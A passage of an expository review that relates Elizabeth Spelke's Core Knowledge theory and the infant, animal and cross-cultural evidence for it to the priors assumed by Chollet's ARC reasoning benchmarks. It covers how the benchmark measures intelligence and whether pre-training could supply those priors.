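# Core Knowledge priors in abstract reasoning benchmarks, and whether pre-training can supply them

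## Core Knowledge, the ARC puzzles and the question that links them

Core Knowledge is a theory in developmental psychology about what infants know before they have had much chance to learn. According to the theory, the human mind begins with a few separate systems, each of which represents one kind of thing, such as objects, places or numbers. Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke gives the fullest statement of the theory in *What Babies Know* (2022), which draws on more than forty years of research by her and many others.

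The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is an artificial intelligence benchmark made up of coloured-grid puzzles. François Chollet, then at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted scores to reflect how well a solver copes with something new, and to depend as little as possible on what it already knew. Since no solver can start from nothing, he let the puzzles rely on a short list, taken from Core Knowledge, of things that practically every human knows.

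People who attempt the puzzles have had this knowledge since early childhood, but a computer program has only what its designers built in and what it has learned from data. Researchers disagree about whether learning alone can supply all the knowledge needed, and rising scores have made the disagreement more pressing. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), described four teams that had passed the grand-prize threshold on the second generation of ARC and an OpenAI model that had completed the third generation in a special test set-up. Such results don't show what knowledge a system started with or how it acquired that knowledge.

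### The six core systems

Spelke proposes that infants have at least six core systems:

- Places: the distances and directions of the fixed surroundings, from which a person or animal works out where it is.
- Objects: nonliving bodies that hold together, go on existing out of sight and move only when something touches them.
- Number: roughly how many things or events there are. Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8.
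- Forms: the shapes and uses of different kinds of things, above all plants. Children in industrial societies turn this system to tools and other artefacts.
- Agents: beings that move themselves, act on objects and pursue goals efficiently.
- Social beings: individuals who engage with one another, share experiences and form lasting bonds.

Of the six systems, Spelke regards those for places, objects and number as the best understood, and she offers the other three as hypotheses. The form system is the least studied, and its name varies. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), a summary for a journal, calls it geometry. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on an ARC solver, describes an earlier account by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler that had four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and a possible fifth for social cognition. Chollet worked from a list of four,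 which is why writing about ARC usually mentions four systems rather than Spelke's current six.

A system is called "core" because it appears early, is specific to one domain, and works automatically and unconsciously. Spelke calls the systems innate where the evidence allows, meaning that they are "present and functional on an infant's first informative encounters" with the things they represent. Each system represents only its own kind of thing. The place system, for example, registers the ridges and borders of the ground but not the objects standing on it. The systems also work the same way whatever a person believes. Adults tell their children that the earth moves around the sun with nothing touching it, yet their object system still treats bodies as things that change their motion only on contact.

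Core systems also have characteristic limits, which help researchers recognize the same system at different ages and in different species. Young infants follow a hidden object by its path and largely ignore its colour and shape, although they notice and remember both. Disoriented toddlers search a room for a hidden toy by the layout of the walls, as rats search for food, and ignore a brightly coloured wall that they could use to find it. Spelke takes such parallels as a sign that the systems are very old. Fish share much of the human place system, and the two lineages separated some 500 million years ago.

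She also argues that these properties belong together. A system inherited from a remote ancestor had to work in every environment where that ancestor's descendants lived, so it could represent only very general features of the world. Such features stay useful at every age and in every culture. And the system could survive hundreds of millions of years of change in the rest of the brain only if later abilities, such as conscious reasoning, could not interfere with it. The argument shows only what is likely, so each system still needs its own evidence. Spelke used it to guide her search for the last three systems.

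On Spelke's account, infants and nonhuman animals cannot flexibly combine information from the different core systems, a limit that matters a good deal for the puzzles. Children gain this ability as they learn a language, which lets them build new concepts from the core ones. A puzzle that depends on the number of shapes inside a boundary requires number, objects and space together. A machine with exactly the core systems of a six-month-old would therefore still solve the puzzles poorly. Core Knowledge could give it terms for describing a grid, but it would still have to find the rule.

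### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle, which the literature calls a task, begins with a few pairs of input and output grids. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid. Chollet's original puzzles have 3.3 of these demonstration pairs on average. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

The solver must choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet at first allowed three tries at each test grid, and after each try the solver learned only whether the answer was right. Competitors in 2025 had two tries, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

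In one of Chollet's examples, the input shows a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in the output the red shape has slid across until it touches the blue one. Most people see this at a glance. A program, however, usually receives a table of whole numbers, each standing for a colour, in which nothing marks the red cells as a single object. To find the rule as people see it, the program must group those cells into an object, recognise the same object in a new position in the output, and notice that contact with the blue shape stopped it. Chollet calls this family of assumptions objectness. The other families on his list concern goals, counting, and basic geometry and topology. Topology is the study of properties that survive stretching, such as having a hole or lying inside a boundary.

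The benchmark has had three generations. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for Chollet's original 1,000 puzzles, most of which can be solved by finding one transformation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several rules that interact, apply in sequence or change with the context (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop and which now runs the benchmark, restricts all three generations to Core Knowledge. Its report on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also rules out letters, digits, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

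### Priors and where they come from

A prior is what a learner knows or assumes before it sees a task's examples. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's introduction to the benchmark, contrasts prior knowledge with experience, which is the new and relevant information a learner picks up about the task. In the puzzle with the red and blue shapes, the demonstration pairs are experience, and the assumption that adjoining red cells form one object is a prior.

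A closely related idea is inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose that in every demonstration the blue shape lies to the right of the red one, with exactly three empty columns between them. "Slide red until it touches blue" and "slide red three columns to the right" then fit the examples equally well. A learner that prefers the first rule has a bias towards contact. If the gap in the test grid is five columns wide, the two rules give different answers, so the learner's bias determines whether it gets the right one. Some bias is unavoidable, because a learner must make assumptions about data to learn anything from it. Chollet draws this lesson from the No Free Lunch theorem, a result in the mathematics of learning.

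Many of the solvers in dispute are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the program's outputs closer to the desired ones, and it can happen at three stages.

Pre-training comes first and uses a large body of general data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word in text. To complete "the ball rolled behind the sofa and came out on the other ...", it helps to have learned that objects still exist when they are hidden. Researchers disagree about whether models learn anything that general, or only that "side" often follows "other".

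Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A team might take the same language model and train it further on several thousand grid puzzles, so that it adapts to grids and to the kinds of rules people invent for them.

Test-time training happens later still, once the solver has the puzzle. The solver adjusts its weights on the puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering. With the red and blue shapes, it would train briefly on the three or so pairs that show red sliding towards blue, then fill in the test grid. Chollet and Knoop's contest report credits this technique with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Some solvers skip pre-training and start from random weights, training only on the puzzle at hand.

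Solvers can also skip this kind of training and instead search for a program that does what the demonstrations show. A programmer usually writes a domain-specific language (DSL) for the search, which is a small programming language whose basic operations suit one kind of task. A DSL for ARC might contain "find connected shapes", "reflect" and "slide until contact". The search tries combinations of these operations until one turns every demonstration input into the corresponding output. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used brute-force search over a library of hand-made operations, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this approach remained dominant for the next three years.

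A solver can thus get a prior from evolution, a programmer or earlier data. Evolution can supply it, as Spelke believes it did for infants. Chollet points out that natural selection passes information into the genes very slowly, and only about features of the environment that stay stable over long periods, so he expects inherited priors to be few and largely common to many species. A programmer can supply a built-in prior by writing "slide until contact" into a DSL or by designing a network that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the grid. A learned prior comes from earlier data, through pre-training or fine-tuning.

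The three are less distinct than the list suggests. The team that won the 2025 competition made heavy use of synthetic puzzles, and people who write a program to generate puzzles build their own idea of a puzzle into the data. The network learns its priors from examples, but a programmer's choices have shaped those examples. Evolution may work in a similar way. Studies of fetal mice have found that, before the animal has seen anything, spontaneous activity in its visual system imitates the flow of images past a moving animal. Spelke speculates that brain activity before birth might also simulate solid bodies moving and colliding. If so, some of the knowledge that looks inherited would come from training on data that the brain generates for itself.

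In 2019 Chollet argued that general AI systems should have the Core Knowledge priors hard-coded, but he also remarked in the same paper that the public training puzzles could familiarize an algorithm with them. Chollet and Knoop's report on the 2025 contest goes further and lists learning these priors as one of the purposes of those puzzles.

### Two questions about data

The dispute over machines is about whether data can supply priors like these at all, and whether about as much experience as a child has would be enough. An answer to one question need not answer the other.

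Both sides can agree that a learner with no bias would learn nothing, but they disagree about how specific the starting assumptions have to be. A designer might give a network only the general assumption that neighbouring cells tend to be related, and hope that with enough data it will learn the more specific one that objects persist when hidden. If the network learns this and applies it to puzzles unlike anything in its training, data has supplied the prior. If it fails at either step however much data it sees, someone will have to build the prior in.

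The second question arises because ARC is meant to measure intelligence, which Chollet defines as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors and experience into new skills. He warns that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" as much skill as they like. By this measure, a system that needed a library's worth of text to grasp what a toddler grasps would be an inefficient learner, even if it solved the puzzles well. Spelke, a psychologist, similarly observes that the machines that beat people at chess and Go process far more information than any person could take in, while small children gain a commonsense understanding of their surroundings from far less.

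How much experience a child has before acquiring these priors is debatable. By Spelke's definition, a core system already works on the infant's first informative encounter, so it requires almost no learning after birth. The ARC literature uses a looser definition. ARC Prize describes the priors as present at birth or acquired very early with little explicit instruction, and Chollet and Knoop write in their contest report that children acquire them "typically before age four". Four years of seeing, moving and handling things provide a great deal of data, but of a different kind from text. There is no agreed way to convert hours of sight into words, so any comparison between a child's experience and a language model's will be rough.

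The answer for machines could differ from the answer for infants. If data can supply the priors, but only in quantities no child ever meets, engineers could do without built-in priors and Spelke could still be right that infants are born with them. If as much experience as a child gets turned out to be enough, the claim that infants must be born with these systems would lose one of its supports. Infants might still be born with them, since evolution can build in what an animal could also have learned.

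Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Experiments with infants and newborn animals can show whether a creature has a prior before any experience that could teach it, and studies of people without schooling can show whether notions of number and geometry depend on being taught. Neither can show that a machine has to start the same way. Examining the puzzles can establish how much solving them depends on Core Knowledge and how much on other knowledge. Theoretical arguments could in principle rule out certain kinds of learner before anyone builds them.

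The most direct test is to control a network's training data and then check whether the network treats, say, a half-hidden shape as one object. Success proves that this kind and amount of data was enough for that network, but failure is less conclusive because another network might have succeeded with the same data.

A puzzle solver that uses no outside data has only its designers' priors and the puzzle's own examples to work with, so its score indicates how far those can go without pre-training. A solver built on a pre-trained model can show that large amounts of data are enough to produce right answers, but it can't help answer the second question if it was trained on far more data than a child takes in. A right answer may also come from the wrong rule. If the correct rule is to move an object until it touches another, a solver that always moves it three columns will still fill in every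 cell correctly when the gap in the test grid is three columns wide. To find out which concepts a model relies on, researchers have to change the puzzles so that the two rules give different answers, or get the model to state its rule and compare that with the grid it produced.

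## Experiments with infants, newborn animals and people without schooling

Infants cannot follow instructions or describe what they see, so research on what they know relies mostly on where they look and for how long. In a typical experiment, a baby watches the same event repeatedly until the baby loses interest, which is called habituation. The experimenter then shows two new events, one possible and one that breaks a rule, such as the rule that solid things don't pass through each other. If babies look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter concludes that they expected something else. Much of the evidence for Core Knowledge comes from this method, called violation of expectation, and critics often dispute what longer looking means.

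### Partly hidden objects

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke published a test of whether infants see a partly hidden thing as one object. They showed 4-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle, so that only the two ends were visible. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them, in turn, a complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. An infant who had seen the partly hidden rod as one object should find the two short rods more surprising.

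The infants' response depended on whether the rod had moved. When it had stood still, they looked equally at both displays, as though they had formed no view of what was behind the block. Spelke reports the same result for triangles, spheres and cubes. When the two ends had moved back and forth together, the infants treated them as parts of one rod. In a later experiment, infants sat in a moving chair, which separated the rod's own motion from the motion of its image across the eye. They saw a connected rod whenever the rod itself moved, even if the chair's motion kept its image still, but not when only the image moved.

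Infants also use motion to judge where one object ends and the next begins. *Gestalt relations and object perception* (1993) describes experiments in which infants of 3 and 5 months saw two touching objects that differed in colour, texture and shape. The infants treated them as two objects if they moved separately, but as one if they stood still or moved together. This makes it harder to derive ARC's priors directly from the infant research, because the first two generations of the puzzles are still pictures. A person who sees a red shape beside a blue one as two objects is using a difference of colour that infants of this age seem to ignore.

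Newborns appeared to fail the rod test. Alan Slater and colleagues, in *Newborn and older infants' perception of partly occluded objects* (1990), showed the moving rod to babies a few days old. The babies afterwards looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Infants may learn during their first months that things continue behind other things, or their eyesight may have to mature first. *The development of contour processing*, a review of how vision joins up edges, notes that young infants do better when the block is narrow, and links their reliance on motion to the early development of one pathway in the visual system.

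In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns perceived the rod's complete shape when it jumped rapidly from place to place, as it would under a strobe light. Spelke regards this sensitivity to jumping motion as a signature of the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure beneath the cortex. If she is right, the earlier study showed newborns the wrong kind of motion. The finding weakens the claim that infants must learn to see the two ends as one object. But it depends on an unusual display, and seeing a flickering rod as whole is a much more limited ability than a general understanding of objects.

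### Objects that are out of sight

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants younger than about 9 months do not know that a hidden object still exists, because they don't lift a cloth to get at a toy they saw being covered. But this task requires infants to do one thing in order to do another, which they only begin to manage at that age. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore devised a test that required only looking, described in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985).

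Experimenters tested 21 infants, whose average age was 5 months and 12 days. Each infant watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they were used to it. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped against the box after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, and when it came back the box was standing unharmed. A one-way mirror allowed the experimenters to switch unnoticed to an identical stage with no box in it.

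The impossible event repeated the full swing that the infants had already tired of, while the possible event showed a shorter movement that was new to them. An infant who had forgotten the box should therefore have looked longer at the shorter movement, but the infants looked longer at the impossible event. A control experiment, in which the box stood to one side of the screen's path, supported the researchers' interpretation.

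*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with 24 infants aged about four and a half months. Half saw the screen move with no box behind it and looked equally at the full and the shortened swing. The other half saw the box and looked longer at the full swing. At three and a half months, only infants who had habituated quickly showed the effect. *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties* reports that by seven months, infants also take account of how tall the hidden object is and whether it can be squashed.

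*Origins of Knowledge* (Spelke et al., 1992) tested infants with falling and rolling balls. In one experiment, 4-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor. The experimenters next put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. When they raised the screen, the infants looked longer if the ball lay on the floor beneath the shelf than if it lay on the shelf, although they had always seen it on the floor before. Infants aged two and a half months also looked longer when a ball seemed to have rolled through a wall.

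These expectations are narrower than an adult's. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found in *Early knowledge of object motion* that infants of 6 and 10 months expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. Infants of 4 and 6 months did not seem to expect the path to be smooth, as inertia requires. Even at 10 months, infants who have watched a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind one screen show no surprise when the screen is removed to reveal a single object. *Divisive language*, Dillon's commentary on Spelke's book, cites an experiment by Fei Xu in which infants did expect two objects after hearing a different name for each.

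### What a long look means

Infants may look longer at an event for reasons other than surprise. They often prefer something familiar until they know it well, and only then turn to something new. In the drawbridge test, the impossible event included the full swing that infants had already seen. Infants who were still taking in that movement might look at it longer without considering the box.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested whether impossibility drives infants' looking by varying what the infants had grown used to. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through one. All the infants then saw all three events and a fourth, a short swing with no block. If impossibility drives looking, the swing that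 seemed to pass through the block should attract attention whichever event the infants were habituated to. The researchers concluded instead that looking depended on novelty and familiarity.

Incomplete habituation is central to this explanation. Baillargeon ended habituation after nine trials even if an infant's looking time had not dropped by half. She kept such infants in the analysis, though they made up only 3 of the 24 in her first experiment. In *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, Bogartz et al. (2000) cited a study of 8-month-olds that found a preference for the familiar after as many as 20 trials. But Baillargeon's control group is hard to explain this way, because those infants had grown used to the same full swing and showed no preference for it when there was no box.

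Other measures give some support to the idea that infants are surprised. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, secretly swapped one object for another and found that 6-month-olds responded with more social looking, a measure meant to separate surprise from interest in something new. *Quantifying 'surprise' in capuchin monkeys* summarizes research in which infants examined objects that had behaved unexpectedly, banging those that had seemed to pass through walls and dropping those that had seemed to float. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, adds that experiments on reaching corroborate all the findings about objects in her book.

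The newest work on pupil size is less encouraging. Pupils tend to widen when a person is surprised or thinking hard. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, showed infants of 9 to 10 months short picture sequences about solidity, cohesion (whether a thing holds together), number and human action. Pupil size did not differ between expected and unexpected endings in any of the four areas. However, only 21 of the 65 infants gave enough usable data, and still pictures may be a poor substitute for moving objects. Recordings of brain activity in a partly overlapping group of infants, by contrast, had shown a response to the unexpected endings.

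Large replications have also made researchers more cautious about infant studies in general. ManyBabies, founded in 2015, coordinates the same experiment across dozens of laboratories. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review its first decade in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. The first project, with 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. The next three produced results that were null or opposite to the prediction. One of them, in 37 laboratories, looked for infants' reported preference for characters who help others. Another, which Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) published as *ManyBabies 3*, tested infants' learning of abstract rules.

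None of the four projects repeated the tests of solidity or hidden objects, so the object findings have not been tested at this scale. McMillan and colleagues warn that larger samples cannot settle what an infant's look means. *ManyBabies 5* describes a fifth project that addresses this problem by investigating when infants switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new.

### Newly hatched chicks

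Experimenters can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, and chicks can walk soon afterward. They also imprint, meaning they adopt a conspicuous object they see early on as a companion and try to stay near it. Experimenters can therefore measure where a chick chooses to walk instead of how long it looks at something, as they do with infants.

In 1995, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara used imprinting to repeat the test of partly hidden objects with chicks. Chicks that had imprinted on a partly covered triangle later preferred a complete triangle to one made up of the fragments they had seen. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara tested chicks with fully hidden objects. They raised each chick alone with a small object and let it watch the object disappear behind one of two identical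 screens. The chick then faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant, only one of which could have hidden the object. The chicks consistently went to that screen. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did just as well.

The chick experiment is stronger evidence than any looking-time result from 5-month-olds, because the researchers knew what the chicks had experienced and the chicks' actions depended on an object they could not see. However, the chicks had some practice following the object behind screens, so the experiment cannot rule out very rapid learning. It also led computer scientists to compare chicks directly with machines by training models on the views that such chicks receive.

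### Small and large numbers

Infants seem to deal with number in two ways. They keep track of up to about three objects individually, which gives them an exact count of small groups without a special system for number. *Factors influencing infants' ability to update object representations in memory* (Moher and Feigenson, 2013) describes how 5-month-olds who see a second object go behind a screen expect to find two there. Moore and Cocas (2006) offer a simpler explanation for the corresponding subtraction experiments. The "wrong" number of objects was also the number visible just before the screen went up, so infants may have looked longer at what was familiar. For larger groups, infants use the approximate system that Spelke counts as core. Newborns can tell 4 from 12; when researchers played them runs of syllables, they looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. By 6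 months infants can tell apart numbers that differ only by a factor of two. Brain recordings from infants and adults show the same division. The response grows from one dot to three, as if people attended to each dot separately. It does not grow from 8 dots to 24, but it does register a change from one large number to another. Spelke now warns that nobody knows whether the imprecision comes from the number system itself or from the perception and memory that work with it.

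### Geometry in rooms and on paper

Ken Cheng and Randy Gallistel first tested rats in a rectangular room, where each corner has the same shape as the one diagonally opposite. The rats could have used a white wall or a smell to tell the two corners apart, but they used neither. Spelke and Linda Hermer then found that disoriented 18-month-old toddlers also search by the layout of the walls, without using landmarks. The toddlers had noticed the landmarks, because they used them when they were not disoriented.

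Sang Ah Lee and colleagues then showed that children's use of a room's shape to find their way depends on small differences in perceived distance. They covered the walls of a square room with dots whose sizes made it look slightly rectangular, and children found their way as if it were. When dots made a slightly rectangular room look square, the children failed. Adults use landmarks when there are any. In a bare room, many said they were only guessing, yet they searched only the corners that fitted the room's shape.

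By eighteen months, a child has had time to learn a good deal about rooms, so the case for an innate system relies heavily on animals. The animal evidence may point to more than one system. In *Is there only one innate modular system for spatial navigation?*, Duval notes that the hippocampal cells that help a mouse keep track of how far it has travelled also respond to smells. A system that responds only to the shape of the surroundings could not work that way, so he proposes at least two further systems. Spelke concedes that navigation by landmarks deserved more attention than she gave it, but doubts that it needs its own core system.

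The shape of a room is also quite different from the shapes in a grid puzzle. Spelke assigns the two to different systems, one for places and one for forms, and Dillon's laboratory found traces of both in educated adults. Participants saw two line segments that formed an open figure and clicked where the next point should go. They continued the figure as a zigzag when the experimenters called it a path with stops, and closed it into a parallelogram when they called it the edge of an object. Participants also made a zigzag when the figure was described as abstract points and lines.

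Some of the geometry in ARC may not develop early. Many puzzles require the solver to rotate a shape, and the evidence that infants can do this mentally is weak. *An Investigation of Mental Rotation* describes two attempts to replicate a well-known positive finding, one in a laboratory and one online. The attempts tested 166 infants in total, aged 6 to 12 months, and neither found evidence of mental rotation.

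Studies of people without schooling test which intuitions adults have if nobody has taught them geometry. In *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2006), Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke tested the Mundurukú of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has few words for geometry. Each item had six pictures. Five shared a property, such as parallel lines or a right angle, and participants pointed to the one that didn't. The Mundurukú were right about two times in three, compared with one in six for guessing. Mundurukú adults, Mundurukú children and American children all scored about the same, and American adults scored higher.

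The Mundurukú did well with straight lines, parallels, simple figures and the difference between connected and unconnected shapes. They did badly when they had to relate a shape to a transformed copy, such as its mirror image. The study shows that people can have many geometric intuitions without lessons, maps or a geometrical vocabulary. It can't separate what they were born with from what they learned by building houses and walking through forest, because even the children in the study were old enough to have had a lot of experience seeing and moving around.

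If these intuitions were part of an ancient core system, other primates might share them. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues tested this in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021). Participants looked for the odd one out among several four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner slightly out of place. French adults, kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling all found it more easily when the other shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. Baboons that had learned to find the odd one out among other pictures did no better with regular shapes than with irregular ones. Researchers have since used the test on AI models.

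The baboon result is consistent with Spelke's view that people build Euclidean geometry by combining the place and form systems through language. It suggests that seeing a square as special is part of what people build rather than what they share with other animals. That would put part of Chollet's "basic geometry" outside Core Knowledge in the strict sense.

### Topology

Topology, which Chollet listed together with geometry, is not one of Spelke's six systems. The evidence for it comes mainly from vision research. In *Topological Structure in Visual Perception* (1982), Lin Chen proposed that the visual system registers topological properties before exact shape. He flashed pairs of figures at people for a few milliseconds. They could tell a disk from a ring, which has a hole, more reliably than from a square or a triangle, even though the ring and the disk are both round in outline. John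 Rubin and Nancy Kanwisher objected in *Topological perception: Holes in an experiment* (1985) that simpler differences between the figures, such as the amount of light they gave off, could explain the result.

Evidence from infants is sparse. In *Newborns' perceptual categorization for closed and open geometric forms* (2003), Chiara Turati and colleagues found that babies a few days old could group shapes by whether their outline was closed. Closure is one topological property, and the result does not show that newborns notice it before others or can tell whether a dot lies inside a boundary.

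Infants learn a lot about containers. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) describes experiments in which infants remembered different features of an object depending on whether it went into a container or behind a screen. With a tall container, for example, they remembered the object's width, which determines whether it will fit. But fitting into a container is a matter of how solid bodies behave, and the object system could handle it without any general notion of inside and outside. Spelke's systems cover other parts of topology in a similarly piecemeal way. The object system represents whether a body holds together, and the form system, according to Dillon, recognizes closed figures. A puzzle that asks the solver to fill every enclosed region therefore has less support from infant research than one in which a shape slides until it hits another.

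### Is it knowledge, and is six the right number?

Some psychologists accept most of the findings about objects but not the word "knowledge". Scholl argues that infants may simply see the world as made up of lasting objects, as adults do. This would happen in "mid-level vision", the stage that groups edges and surfaces into things before conscious thought begins. His best evidence is that results from infants have repeatedly predicted results in adult vision, and vice versa. Infants have trouble following something that breaks apart, which led researchers to test adults and find that their visual tracking suffers in the same way. Researchers then returned to infants, who lost track of how much food there was when they saw a single cracker split in two.

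Spelke once held nearly the opposite view, that infants understand objects through something like reasoning, but research on adult vision persuaded her to abandon it. She now grants that Scholl's view may be the simplest explanation of the parallels, but she does not adopt it. She places core knowledge between perception and thought, because finding the way to a place out of sight, or remembering how two people are related, draws on lasting memories and on the hippocampus, which few scientists would call part of perception. Her argument is much stronger for places and people than for objects, and most of Scholl's evidence is about objects. If he is right about objects, a machine would need to group the parts of a scene as vision does, but it would not need separate beliefs about what objects are.

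In another 2024 commentary, Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu regard the systems for objects and number as perceptual, and those for agents and social beings as closer to belief. In earlier experiments, they showed adults and preschoolers a few events that broke a core principle, such as a ball going through a wall, and both groups became more willing to predict violations in new events. Participants gave up principles about agents more readily than principles about objects, where they tended to explain away apparent violations, for example by suggesting a gap behind the screen. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, from December 2025, describes experiments on solidity, continuity and contact with adults and children aged 4 to 6.

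Spelke replies that these experiments changed explicit beliefs but not the core systems beneath them. She points out that mathematicians reasoning about spaces of many dimensions still activate the same brain systems that children use for simple number and geometry tasks. The reply is consistent, but it could be used to explain away any evidence of change. Liu and Xu suggest testing it by distracting people who have just learned to expect violations. If the core principles survive intact, these people should fall back on the old predictions.

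Other critics think Spelke posits too little innate structure. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, argue that the important question is what a mind has before any learning, whether or not it is organized into neat systems. They expect this to include attentional biases, a universal grammar and some notion of what is possible as opposed to actual. They say a learner with no notion of possibility could not frame the idea in order to learn it.

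Spelke resists a long list because of what she calls "the curse of a compositional mind". The more concepts a child can combine, the more combinations the child has to search to find a useful one. Margolis and Laurence answer that a learner with only sensory concepts can also go through endless useless combinations, and that adults cope well with far more concepts than infants have. Spelke responds that language narrows the search, since the common words of a language point children towards the concepts that its speakers find useful. She partly agrees with her critics about possibility. When a rat comes to a blocked path, it pauses while cells in its hippocampus run through alternative routes. This looks like a way to represent what might happen, but she thinks it is built on the place system.

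### From "early" to "innate"

The most basic objection is that calling an ability innate does not explain how it arises. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, argue that genes and environment act together from conception, so no ability is inherited ready-made. An ability present at birth still has a history to investigate, and it need not be more fundamental than one that appears later, such as walking. They also object that most of Spelke's evidence comes from infants who have had months of experience. In their view, raising animals without some experience can show only that the experience was probably not needed, and an animal's ability may differ from its human counterpart as a bird's wing differs from an arm.

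Spelke answers that her critics set a standard no experiment could meet. They want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone has ruled it out, but some kinds, such as the animal's own heartbeat, can't be removed from a living animal. They also define learning as any change in function that results from experience. She considers this too broad because it would count a change in thinking caused by a concussion as learning. She considers an ability learned if an infant's informative encounters with the things it concerns have shaped it.

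She has also revised her definition of "innate" to refer to the first "effective informational" encounters, rather than the first perceptual encounters, as in the book. Under the new wording, an ability can be innate even if poor eyesight conceals it at first, which may be what happened with newborns and the smoothly moving rod. But a failure at birth now counts against innateness only if researchers can show separately that the baby took in enough information to succeed.

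The two sides are partly answering different questions. Moore and Lewkowicz ask how an ability comes about, while Spelke asks whether infants learn about objects from encounters with them. She does not claim that the brain develops without activity, and she speculates that such activity plays a large part in development before birth.

Age alone is an unreliable guide to whether an ability is learned. Newborns respond differently to different languages, but they learned to do so by hearing speech in the womb. An ability can also appear well after birth without being learned. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats and cats in the dark and then put them on a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered by glass. The rats avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light. The cats at first walked on both sides and began to avoid the deep one only after some days, as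 their vision improved, even though they had never fallen when they walked on it.

The evidence from the first days of human life is limited. Besides passing the tests with the jumping rod and the syllables, newborns can recognize a cube's real size at different distances, according to the review *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* The tests of solidity start at two and a half months and the drawbridge test at three and a half. By then an infant has been awake for hundreds of hours and has seen many things pass behind others, so it could have learned by watching that hidden things persist. It is less likely to have learned this by handling things, because infants of that age have barely begun to reach for them.

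## What the ARC puzzles take for granted

Chollet lists the knowledge his puzzles assume because his measure of intelligence depends on how much a solver knew beforehand. In simplified form, Chollet rates a system on each task by the following ratio and averages the results over many tasks:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

A system therefore rates highly if it becomes good at unfamiliar tasks with little relevant knowledge and little practice.

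Except for skill, every term in the ratio compares lengths of description. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task well enough, and H(S) the length of its shortest description. The system's priors are the share of that length that its starting state makes unnecessary:

priors = (H(S) − H(S | starting system)) / H(S)

Suppose describing S takes 1,000 symbols from scratch, but only 400 given the starting system. The priors are then 0.6. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the new and relevant information the system receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is the share of S still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the practice examples. It is zero if that program also works on the test.

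Suppose two systems solve a puzzle equally well, each with 0.2 of experience, but one has priors of 0.2 and the other 0.6. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the system that knew less rates twice as high even if the difficulty was the same for both. Only relevant knowledge lowers a system's rating. In a grid puzzle, knowing French history has almost no effect, but a ready-made routine for filling enclosed regions can lower the rating a great deal.

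Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, because no general method finds the shortest description of a program. Chollet therefore recommends, more simply, that a test list all the priors it assumes and that researchers compare only systems with similar priors. A system with fewer priors than the test assumes is at a disadvantage, and one with more should not take the test. On a strict reading, this rules out comparing people with language models trained on much of the internet, since the training data may include a great deal of relevant material.

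### The four families of priors

Chollet divides objectness into cohesion, persistence and contact. Cohesion is the assumption that a grid consists of objects, which a solver picks out by grouping cells that share a colour or cells that touch. These criteria can conflict. A red patch touching a blue one counts as one object if the solver groups by touch but two if it groups by colour, so the solver must work out from the demonstrations which criterion applies.

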